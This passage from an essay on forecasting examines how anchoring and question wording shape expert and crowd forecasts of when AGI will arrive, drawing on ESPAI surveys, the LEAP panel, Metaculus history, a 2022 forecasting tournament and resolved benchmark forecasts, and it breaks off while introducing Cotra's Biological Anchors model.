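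The years in the fixed-years question could also be anchors. Respondents saw 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answers rose in equal steps, from 10% to 30% to 50%, although the second gap between the years is twice as long as the first. Some of them may have responded to a year's place in the list as much as to the year itself. If so, a list with later years would have given a later median. AI Impacts asked about 50 years instead of 40 for every other milestone. It used 40 for HLMI by mistake in an early survey and kept it so that the results would remain comparable. Nobody has randomly varied the list for HLMI, so the effect of the mistake is unknown.

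Some evidence from outside AI suggests that the range of answers on a form affects forecasts. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, Dellavigna, Otis and Vivalt asked people to predict the results of three field experiments in development economics. They randomly varied the form in four ways, including whether it showed a small or a large reference value and whether people answered on a narrow or a wide slider. Most changes made little difference, but people with wider sliders gave higher forecasts. A famous date for AGI is more like a reference value, so the weak effect of those values is mildly reassuring. The latest year in a list of possible answers is more like the end of a slider, so it may affect forecasts more.

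The wording effect is not universal, either. After fitting curves to the answers about AI's subjective experience, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between people who named years and people who named probabilities. The raw medians do show the usual pattern of later forecasts from people who gave probabilities. Researchers in that group gave 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2071, while the group that named years put 50% at 2050. But the difference runs the other way for near dates. The fitted result may be a real exception, or the opposite differences at near and later dates may have canceled out.

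### Tasks and occupations

The largest wording effect in ESPAI comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, the median forecast for FAOL was 69 years later than the one for HLMI, and the gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. The two dates should be close together, because occupations are made of tasks.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) appears in the raw answers, so it is not an artifact of averaging. When asked for a year, the typical respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 50% chance within 70 years. When asked for a probability, the typical respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different questions, so differences between people can't account for the gap.

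Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they list several possible explanations in the preprint of their paper. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. They may also have pictured physical work when thinking of occupations but not when thinking of tasks. And they may have read FAOL as requiring companies to actually replace workers, although the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

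The remaining possibility is that earlier questions anchored the FAOL answers. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and give a date for that too. Their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and health care. Each respondent had therefore just written down a late date when they reached the FAOL question, and their FAOL date couldn't sensibly be earlier than that. People who answered about HLMI had not written down such a date first.

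This sequence would produce late dates whether people were anchoring or thinking more carefully. "Every task" is easy to accept in the abstract, and someone may realize how much it includes only when they have to name the hardest job. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking people to name the hardest task before the HLMI question, without asking for a date for that task. If their HLMI dates were still decades later, the cause would be thinking about the task, because they would have had no earlier date to anchor on.

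No single explanation seems large enough to account for the gap. Allowing for a major disruption to science might reasonably add a few years to a forecast, but the gap is decades. When Adamczewski plotted the FAOL answers, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. With this split, a small change in how many people read the question strictly can move the median a long way. He also notes that one could take the wording effects to mean that expert opinion on the date is "undefined or unstable", which is a different problem from experts disagreeing.

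ESPAI also contains a question that doesn't mention a date for AGI. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the way to human-level performance the area has come in that time. If someone says that their area has covered 20% of the distance in five years, the other 80% would take 20 more years at the same speed. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL.

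The result gives some support to the HLMI answers, because a respondent can't produce it by recalling Kurzweil or rounding to 2050. But the support is weaker than it looks, because the projection is for one area of AI, and all of AI would take as long as its slowest area. The median respondent had also spent only five years in their area, and "20% of the way" may be as much of a guess as "20 years".

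### Three scenarios for 2030

People can anchor on a description as well as on a number. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from LEAP, its panel of experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030 and offered no other options. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The institute reported that, on average, the experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

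Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the slow scenario was already very ambitious. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had to choose a scenario with a great deal of progress in it, and everyone else would see that scenario as the low end of the normal range. Bouchard pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. (That question has stricter conditions than the scenario does, so the comparison is loose.)

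Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that the question asked which scenario matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He thought the panelists could understand that. Some people had told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy agreed that the report should have mentioned the "best matching" condition, and said that LEAP was testing its wording and would share more about the tests.

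Most of the forecasts that Todd scored were too slow, so the slow scenario looks less extravagant than Bouchard thought. But the options may still have influenced the answers, since even a well-chosen scale can influence people. Bouchard's best argument was that nobody can tell from one version of a question how much its wording matters. To find out, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a version whose lowest scenario was close to no progress, and compare the two halves' answers.

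A second problem emerged from the same discussion. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the report presented the answers as the chances of the scenarios. The pseudonymous blogger titotal gave an example of the difference. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. She should then expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to vote "rapid".

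By the same arithmetic in reverse, this panelist's own chance of rapid progress would have been only about 4% if she had answered 23%. Few people do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel said he had answered as if the question asked for a probability. Some panelists probably did the same and others didn't, so no formula can recover what the group believed.

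The institute worded the question this way because a forecast of "rapid progress" can be scored only if there is an agreed way to decide whether it happened, and a vote by the panel provides one. The vote could also be used to reward people for predicting their peers accurately, even if their own views were unusual. Titotal accepted this reasoning but recommended asking for the probability directly and adding the scoreable question separately. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement of the panel. The dispute concerned one of eighteen questions, and titotal did not claim that it invalidated the others.

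### Percentages and odds

In the argument over LEAP, Bouchard cited an older result from the same institute, which is the most extreme wording effect in this area. In a survey published in 2023, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the chances of ten other events, including 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

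The follow-up changed both the format of the answer and the list of examples. Its median was just beyond the example of the newborn president, as one would expect if people had looked for something familiar and rare and gone a little further. But people mostly see odds in lotteries, where the chances are tiny, so the odds format could have lowered the answers even without examples.

Titotal thought the result was strong evidence that both versions of the question anchored people, with rare examples pulling answers toward tiny numbers and percentages pulling them toward the range from 1 to 99. On that view, the 5% is no more trustworthy than the 1 in 15 million. Another participant in the discussion guessed that the examples caused most of the effect, while titotal expected it to persist with very few of them. An experiment could test this by giving one group percentages alongside the rare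 examples and another group odds alongside common ones, such as rolling a particular number on a die.

One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee expected it to be smaller among the experts and superforecasters in the institute's forecasting tournament, because the experts already had views on the subject and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. Titotal agreed, but pointed out that an effect smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be very large. If switching to odds lowered experts' estimates by even three or four orders of magnitude, their answers would mean something entirely different.

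In 2025, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, defended its similar figure of 5% in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She argued that somebody who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them had meant a tiny number. She added that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not. If a few examples of rare events were enough to correct people, those who had thought longest should have come across some and lowered their estimates.

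Her argument handles typing errors well. It is less effective against titotal's point, because someone with no estimate could easily settle on 5% as a polite way to say "unlikely". The experiment hasn't been repeated, as far as Grace knew, and nobody has tried it on AI researchers.

ESPAI's variations on the extinction question had much smaller effects. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the share was 51%. That is hard to reconcile with careful reasoning, because the second event is a special case of the first and can't be more likely. The share was 41% for a version limited to the next hundred years, which is consistent with its narrower scope.

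All these questions ask for the probability of a disaster, so the lesson applies only partly to forecasts of dates. A median forecast is the date by which the probability reaches 50%, and confusing 1% with 0.001% doesn't change it. The confusion would matter more in estimates of the chance of AGI in the next two or three years, at least if most people think that chance is small. People still give very low answers when asked for percentages. For example, the median chance of FAOL within ten years was 0%. But an answer of 0% could mean "impossible" or "one in a million".

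### Anchoring among experts in other fields

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes anchoring as one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites studies of it in finance, management and health care. In the usual experiment, as with the wheel of fortune, people first have to compare the true figure with the anchor. A forecaster who once read an article about AGI arriving in 2029 never had to make that comparison, so anchoring may affect forecasts less than it affects answers in the laboratory.

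Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue sample, saw an AI system's estimate, and then gave a final answer. On average they moved about 51% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. They moved toward it whether that made their answer better or worse, and the effect seemed stronger when they were short of time.

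The AI's suggestion was real advice, unlike the wheel's number, and giving it a weight of one half could be sensible if the AI was as good as the expert. The experts also gave weight to bad suggestions, which is more worrying. A researcher whose own estimate was 2051 and who gave Kurzweil's 2029 the same weight the pathologists gave the AI would report 2040.

The effect of an anchor can also last for days. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) describes experiments that gave people randomly chosen numbers before asking about the economy and about donations. The effect faded but was still present 10 to 14 days later. Earlier studies of how long anchoring lasts had mixed results, though one found an effect after a week. So a researcher who reads about someone's AGI date in the news might still be influenced by it when answering a survey the following week.

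### An experiment with a real AGI date

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that showed forecasters a specific AGI date and measured how far their own dates moved. The closest study is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed people with a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year's relevant work. They rated their agreement with statements about AI on a five-point scale, read a short text, and rated the statements again. Reading the texts didn't significantly change their beliefs. But the texts gave arguments and no dates, and people can have firm views on whether AI is a priority while being unsure when AGI will arrive.

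The missing experiment would not be expensive. One random group could read that Kurzweil predicted AGI by 2029 and another that he predicted a singularity in 2045, and each person would then give their own median date for AGI. If these years influenced forecasters as strongly as the number on the wheel influenced people in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the groups' answers would differ by about six years. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 years, about 300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For comparison, the 2023 ESPAI put its HLMI question to 1,714 people.

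The dates should be chosen carefully. The experiments on economic expectations tried 51 anchors, from 0% to 100%, and the anchors worked best when one was clearly below the range in which people's answers were most sensitive and the other clearly above it. Both 2029 and 2045 are earlier than ESPAI's median of 2047, so they might move people less than a pair such as 2029 and 2100. Another group should see the same years presented as the output of a random-number generator. If Kurzweil's 2029 moved people no further than a random 2029 did, his reasons would not explain the shift.

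## Panels, tournaments and platforms that record revisions

ESPAI draws a new sample for each round, so it can't show which researchers changed their minds. A panel that questions the same people twice shows how much each person revised their forecast, and a change in the average can't come from a change in who answered. Sarma and colleagues hope such panels will help separate genuine updating from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

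People still leave panels, and those who stay may be more interested in AI than those who quit. Comparing only people who answered both times keeps dropouts from distorting the change in forecasts, but the result describes only the people who stayed.

### LEAP's first repeated question

The Forecasting Research Institute sends LEAP's members new questions roughly once a month. *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and staff at policy think tanks.

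The institute repeated a question for the first time in April and May 2026, when it again asked panelists how much impact AI will have had by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists assign probabilities to the levels, and these give an expected level for each panelist.

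The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the forecasts of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, nine months apart. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

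If individual changes followed a bell curve, those shares imply a standard deviation of around 0.9 levels, more than four times the average rise of 0.20. Many panelists probably gave a somewhat different answer because they had rethought the question, not because of anything that had happened in AI. But these differences mostly cancel out across two hundred experts, leaving a standard error of about 0.06, so the average rise is very unlikely to be chance.

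A panelist could learn a great deal about AI in nine months without changing their answer by a full level, which is the difference between electricity and agriculture. The 74% therefore doesn't show that panelists were anchored to their earlier answers.

The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Superforecasters may have been catching up with evidence that the experts had already taken into account. They may also have been influenced by the experts' forecasts, since the institute had published the panel's early results in November 2025. Surveying the same panel repeatedly rules out changes in the sample as an explanation, but its members can still read about one another's forecasts.

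### A median with a condition attached

In the same wave, panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

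The panel median of 2050 that Lee reported is therefore conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. A forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and assigns half of that probability to the years up to 2050, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050. Her unconditional median is the year by which 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional probability reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median at about 2057.

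The estimate is rough. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year probably declines between 2050 and 2065, which would put the true point a little before the middle of that range. The calculation also combines the median answers to separate questions as if one person had given them all, and panelists who doubt that AGI will come this century probably also give later dates. If the superforecasters' uncertainty has the same shape as the experts', their unconditional median is around 2054.

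The correction changes what the result seems to show about anchoring. The original date, 2050, was 24 years ahead, which matched the horizon that ESPAI found in 2023. The corrected date, 2057, is 31 years ahead, which doesn't match ESPAI but resembles Platt's law. The panel's answers are the same in both cases, so either resemblance is weak evidence about anchoring.

2050 is also a round year. The institute's summary of the wave gives quartiles but not how many panelists named each year, so readers can't tell whether 2050 is the middle of a smooth spread or a spike. The superforecasters' 2047 looks more like a calculated date, but it could also come from rounded answers. If a group has an even number of members and the middle two answered 2045 and 2050, the median is 2047.5.

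Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give some reassurance about heaping in general. Across all questions in the first three waves, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If most of the panel had been adjusting from the same few numbers, they would probably have disagreed less.

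LEAP has asked for an AGI date in this form only once, so it has no individual revisions of that date yet. Metaculus has the longest record of how forecasts of AGI dates have changed.

### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. Two of its questions are about AGI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020. It requires a single system that can do several things, such as solve the maths section of a US college admission test from images of the questions and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question, about "general AI", also requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car.

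The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the Metaculus community's medians for the early years of the easier question, and Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians for both questions at the end of October 2022. The later medians come from saved copies of the Metaculus listings and, for the harder question in February 2025 and February 2026, from the Longterm Wiki.

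| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Years ahead | General AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | | |
| About mid-2022 | October 2042 | 20 | | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5–6 | 2040 | 17–18 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 | | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2.0 | | |
| February 2025 | | | mid-2030 | 5.4 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 | | |
| February 2026 | | | April 2033 | 7.1 |
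| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 | | |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | 1.1 | November 2030 | 4.3 |

The Metaculus median starts at exactly thirty years, when only about 20 people had forecast. By July 2023, 747 people had, so at least 97% of them had joined since the start. The median fell by 24 years, but that doesn't show how far any one person moved, because it mixes revisions with new arrivals. The revisions Metaculus keeps for each user would show individual changes.

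Most of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The median for the easier question dropped about fourteen years between mid-2022 and the end of October, then only about two more by July 2023. One plausible cause of the earlier drop is Gato, a DeepMind system from May 2022 that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm with a single network. The question is about one system that can do everything, so Gato was more relevant to it than a better chatbot would have been. The start of the drop is only roughly dated, though, because The Decoder gives the 2042 figure only as the forecast from "about a year ago".

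In all three readings from December 2024 to June 2026, the median for the easier question stayed two years away, to within a few weeks. This looks like the clearest example of the fixed-horizon pattern, and the period includes the release of DeepSeek's R1 and the first gold-medal performance by AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

But a crowd that had learned nothing in those eighteen months except that the system hadn't arrived should have moved its date even later. In December 2024 the community gave a 25% chance by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. Drawing straight lines between those points gives about a 40% chance that the system would exist by June 2026. It didn't, so the new median should be the midpoint of the remaining 60%, which falls in about March 2029. The actual median in June 2026 was June 2028, nine months earlier.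 By late July it was September 2027, more than a year and a half earlier than waiting alone would have produced.

The crowd did respond to good news, which nearly cancelled the effect of the delay. The three readings at two years ahead could be a coincidence, or people updating their forecasts may have fallen into the habit of answering "about two years". Forecasters may also have expected the capabilities soon but thought nobody would bother to test one system on every item in the list, which included a 1984 video game.

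The median forecast on the harder question hasn't stayed a fixed number of years away. It moved from 2040 to 2030, out to 2033, and back to 2030 eighteen months after it was first there. Moving this much without becoming much more certain is closer to overreaction than to anchoring.

The forecast for the easier question moved earlier three times, then later three times, then earlier once. Four of the six pairs of neighbouring moves share a direction. A fair coin would produce at least that many matches about a third of the time, so there are too few readings for the revision test. Moving to later dates, as the forecast did three times, is also what a forecaster should do while an expected event fails to happen.

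### A median on display

Metaculus users see the crowd's forecast before they enter their own, much as participants in an anchoring experiment see a number before they give an estimate. On a question written by a user named Anthony (2020), a saved copy of the page from December 2024 has the community's median and quartiles next to the boxes for the user's numbers. A copy from October 2025 has the "current estimate" at the top.

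Suppose that the displayed median is 2040, that new evidence points to 2030, and that each visitor gives the displayed number a 36% weight, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. If everyone updates, the median moves to 2033.6. If they return and update again, it moves to 2031.3, and then to 2030.5 in the next round. The displayed median delays the crowd's move to 2030, but the effect fades as people update. Kurzweil's 2029 would keep its effect as an anchor, because it doesn't change when forecasters update.

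The median of a slow crowd like this would move in one direction in smaller and smaller steps. The fourteen-year drop over a few months in 2022 suggests that the displayed median didn't anchor people much, at least while many newcomers were arriving, though it might in a quieter period. Some of the roughly 1,800 participants may not have updated their forecasts for years, and old forecasts slow the median down even if nobody is anchored.

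Seeing the median also makes forecasts less independent, so 1,800 of them are worth far less than 1,800 separate opinions.

The Delphi method deliberately shows experts the group's view. They answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. This can spread information that only one expert had, but it can also pull everyone toward the first round's average, so agreement after the final round could come from either or both. Sarma and colleagues mention a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI between 2014 and 2024.

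### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how discussion affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams, wrote explanations and revised their forecasts. For distant questions, the institute paid them for predicting another group's forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring, because the outcomes were too far off to wait for.

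One tournament question asked when there would be an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the median of the nine AI experts who answered was 2046. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for its easier question and 2040 for its harder one. The tournament's question was between these two in difficulty, so the superforecasters' median was at least twenty years later than the forecast of the Metaculus crowd, which had access to the same news.

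In January 2023, Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with a strong record in competitions, gave AGI about a 30% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by about 2041. Their definition was also based on a demanding Turing test. Two groups of proven forecasters, forecasting within three months of each other, gave dates nearly twenty years apart, although ChatGPT came out in between.

As participants discussed their forecasts over the tournament, the standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. On a related question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the experts' more than tripled. Only nine experts answered one question and five the other, so a single person could have caused the increases.

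The superforecasters may have converged because they pooled good arguments, or because each adjusted toward the team. Reciprocal scoring gave them a reason to guess where others would end up. In their written explanations, teams listed other people's opinions among the arguments for both shorter and longer timelines. They mentioned that Kurzweil had been wrong before and that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Someone determined not to sound like Kurzweil may move away from his date and still end up with a forecast that depends on it.

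A survey after the tournament suggests that many participants had no settled date. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years (by 2072). The superforecasters' median chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year of more than 15% world economic growth, was 3.8%. Their median for the same growth by 2100 was 3%, even though that allowed thirty more years. AI experts gave 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Even after months of work on these topics, participants' answers depended heavily on how the question was asked, which leaves plenty of room for anchoring.

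### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of those 38 were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how likely each group had thought the actual results were.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
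| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups expected slower progress, superforecasters especially. All four errors came from underestimating how fast language models would improve, so they aren't independent.

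Forecasters in the AI Digest survey did better a couple of years later. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers to forecast several measures for the end of 2025. The 421 participants were mostly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI published the results. The last column below, added here, shows how much of the actual change the median forecast covered.

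| Measure | Value shown in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
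| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

On average, the five benchmark forecasts predicted 90% of the change. If people had given the displayed score the same 36% weight as the number from the wheel of fortune, they would have predicted about 64% of the change each time. Only the hacking and revenue forecasts fell below that.

The revenue forecast is the most likely to have been anchored. The survey showed forecasters a total of $4.7 billion, which included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the displayed number. The same multiple of the true number would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for up to 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in one year, while many forecasters who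 explained their answers expected two- to threefold growth.

LEAP's experts were further off than AI Digest's readers. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, their median was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast. A reader pointed out that this score is noisy because the set had 15 problems, of which the model solved five.

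Todd found the same on FrontierMath. His forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, higher than most of the panel's, but AI systems reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The largest error was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

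A 60% chance of an event by 2040 includes some chance that it happens early, so the size of the surprise depends on how much of the 60% belonged to the first year. The Navier–Stokes result came about one year after the forecast. A constant annual chance would have been about 6%, and anyone who expected AI to improve steadily would have put less than that in the first year. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

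ESPAI's researchers expected a longer wait. According to Todd, their median date in December 2024 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, thirty years away, but it seems to have taken less than two. LEAP's experts gave their AGI date in spring 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result, so asking them again would be a good test of whether they revise it in response to news.

### From one-year accuracy to AGI dates

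AI Digest's forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for HLMI was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that this would "naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. But forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it by then, and slightly better if anything, so trusting the AGI dates of people with good short-range forecasts would support later dates just as strongly.

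Epoch AI's explanation is that people who expect AGI later don't necessarily expect slower progress on benchmarks. They may think benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires, and a year of benchmark results can't settle whether they're right. Forecasts of revenue, or of how much work AI does unaided, would be more relevant to that question.

The tournament's results are similar. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-term risks. However, those questions included green hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so skill on them may have little to do with AI, and the views concerned risks rather than AGI dates. Samotsvety also warns that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that came due within 12 months.

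A bet from 2022 suggests a more precise way to learn from short-range results. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* concerned whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and his opponent about 8%. Under Bayes' rule, a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his opponent's, because he had thought it twice as likely. Failure to win gold would have raised the opponent's relative weight by a factor of only 1.1. The opponent proposed these factors and added that not updating much would be reasonable.

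The same rule can be applied to the tournament, where AI experts gave the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give the experts 65 times the weight of the superforecasters. Since the outcomes mostly reflect a single surprise, a factor of about three is more reasonable. Weighting the two groups' dates for advanced AI equally gives 2053, and weighting the experts three to one gives between 2049 and 2050. Three years of results that favored the experts would therefore move the combined date by less than four years. Using the experts' date alone would move it by seven, to 2046.

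That understates how useful the results are, because both groups expected slower progress than actually occurred. Their misses are a reason to move every date earlier, including the experts', and weighting the groups can't do that. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he scored.

### Anchoring on the present

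Forecasters who start from today's situation and adjust too little will underestimate change of every kind. The tournament's AI forecasts fit this pattern, but its climate forecasts overestimated change. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

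Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favors both rules. Still, a general habit of staying too close to the present can't explain these results, because predicting no change would have done at least as well. AI Digest's readers also expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure rose from about 0.4% to about 0.6%.

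Todd's account of his own errors suggests he anchored on the old speed of progress. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. Averaging the two was reasonable at the time and would have looked good if progress had slowed. His other mistake is harder to defend. On a benchmark where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

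LEAP's forecasts for METR's time horizon have a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in hours of expert work, that AI completes 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is a doubling about every seven months, a pace that would reach eight hours around September 2027. But the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters gave almost the same forecast for the end of the year and said 2028 for eight hours.

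An expert could defend the 2030 forecast by arguing that progress will slow sharply in 2027, or that METR will struggle to measure such long tasks. Without such an argument, the near forecast follows the recent trend while the 2030 forecast reflects an older, slower sense of AI progress. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the growth the experts had expected by December.

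## Forecasts calculated from models

LEAP's experts expected much slower progress after December 2026 than before it, and probably few of them noticed the difference. A forecaster who calculates a date has to write down the speed of progress, so anyone can check it. But someone still has to choose that speed, and people can anchor on an input as easily as on a date. A modeler can also keep adjusting the inputs until the answer looks reasonable, and then the calculation adds nothing to the date they already had in mind.

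### How Biological Anchors works

The "anchors" in Cotra's 2020 report are biological quantities, not biases. The report uses them to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI. Several start from the computing power of the human brain and differ in how far ahead the AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another is the total computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, since evolution eventually produced human intelligence.

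According to Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the calculation has four parts:

1. Cotra weighted the anchors to get a range of estimates for the training computation, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10^23.
2. She estimated how fast the price of a FLOP would fall.
3. She estimated how fast companies would increase their spending on training.
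4. She estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce the FLOPs needed for the same result.

The last three parts combine into a yearly growth rate for "effective" computation. If that rate is constant, the wait is

years = log(FLOPs needed / FLOPs used today) / log(yearly growth)

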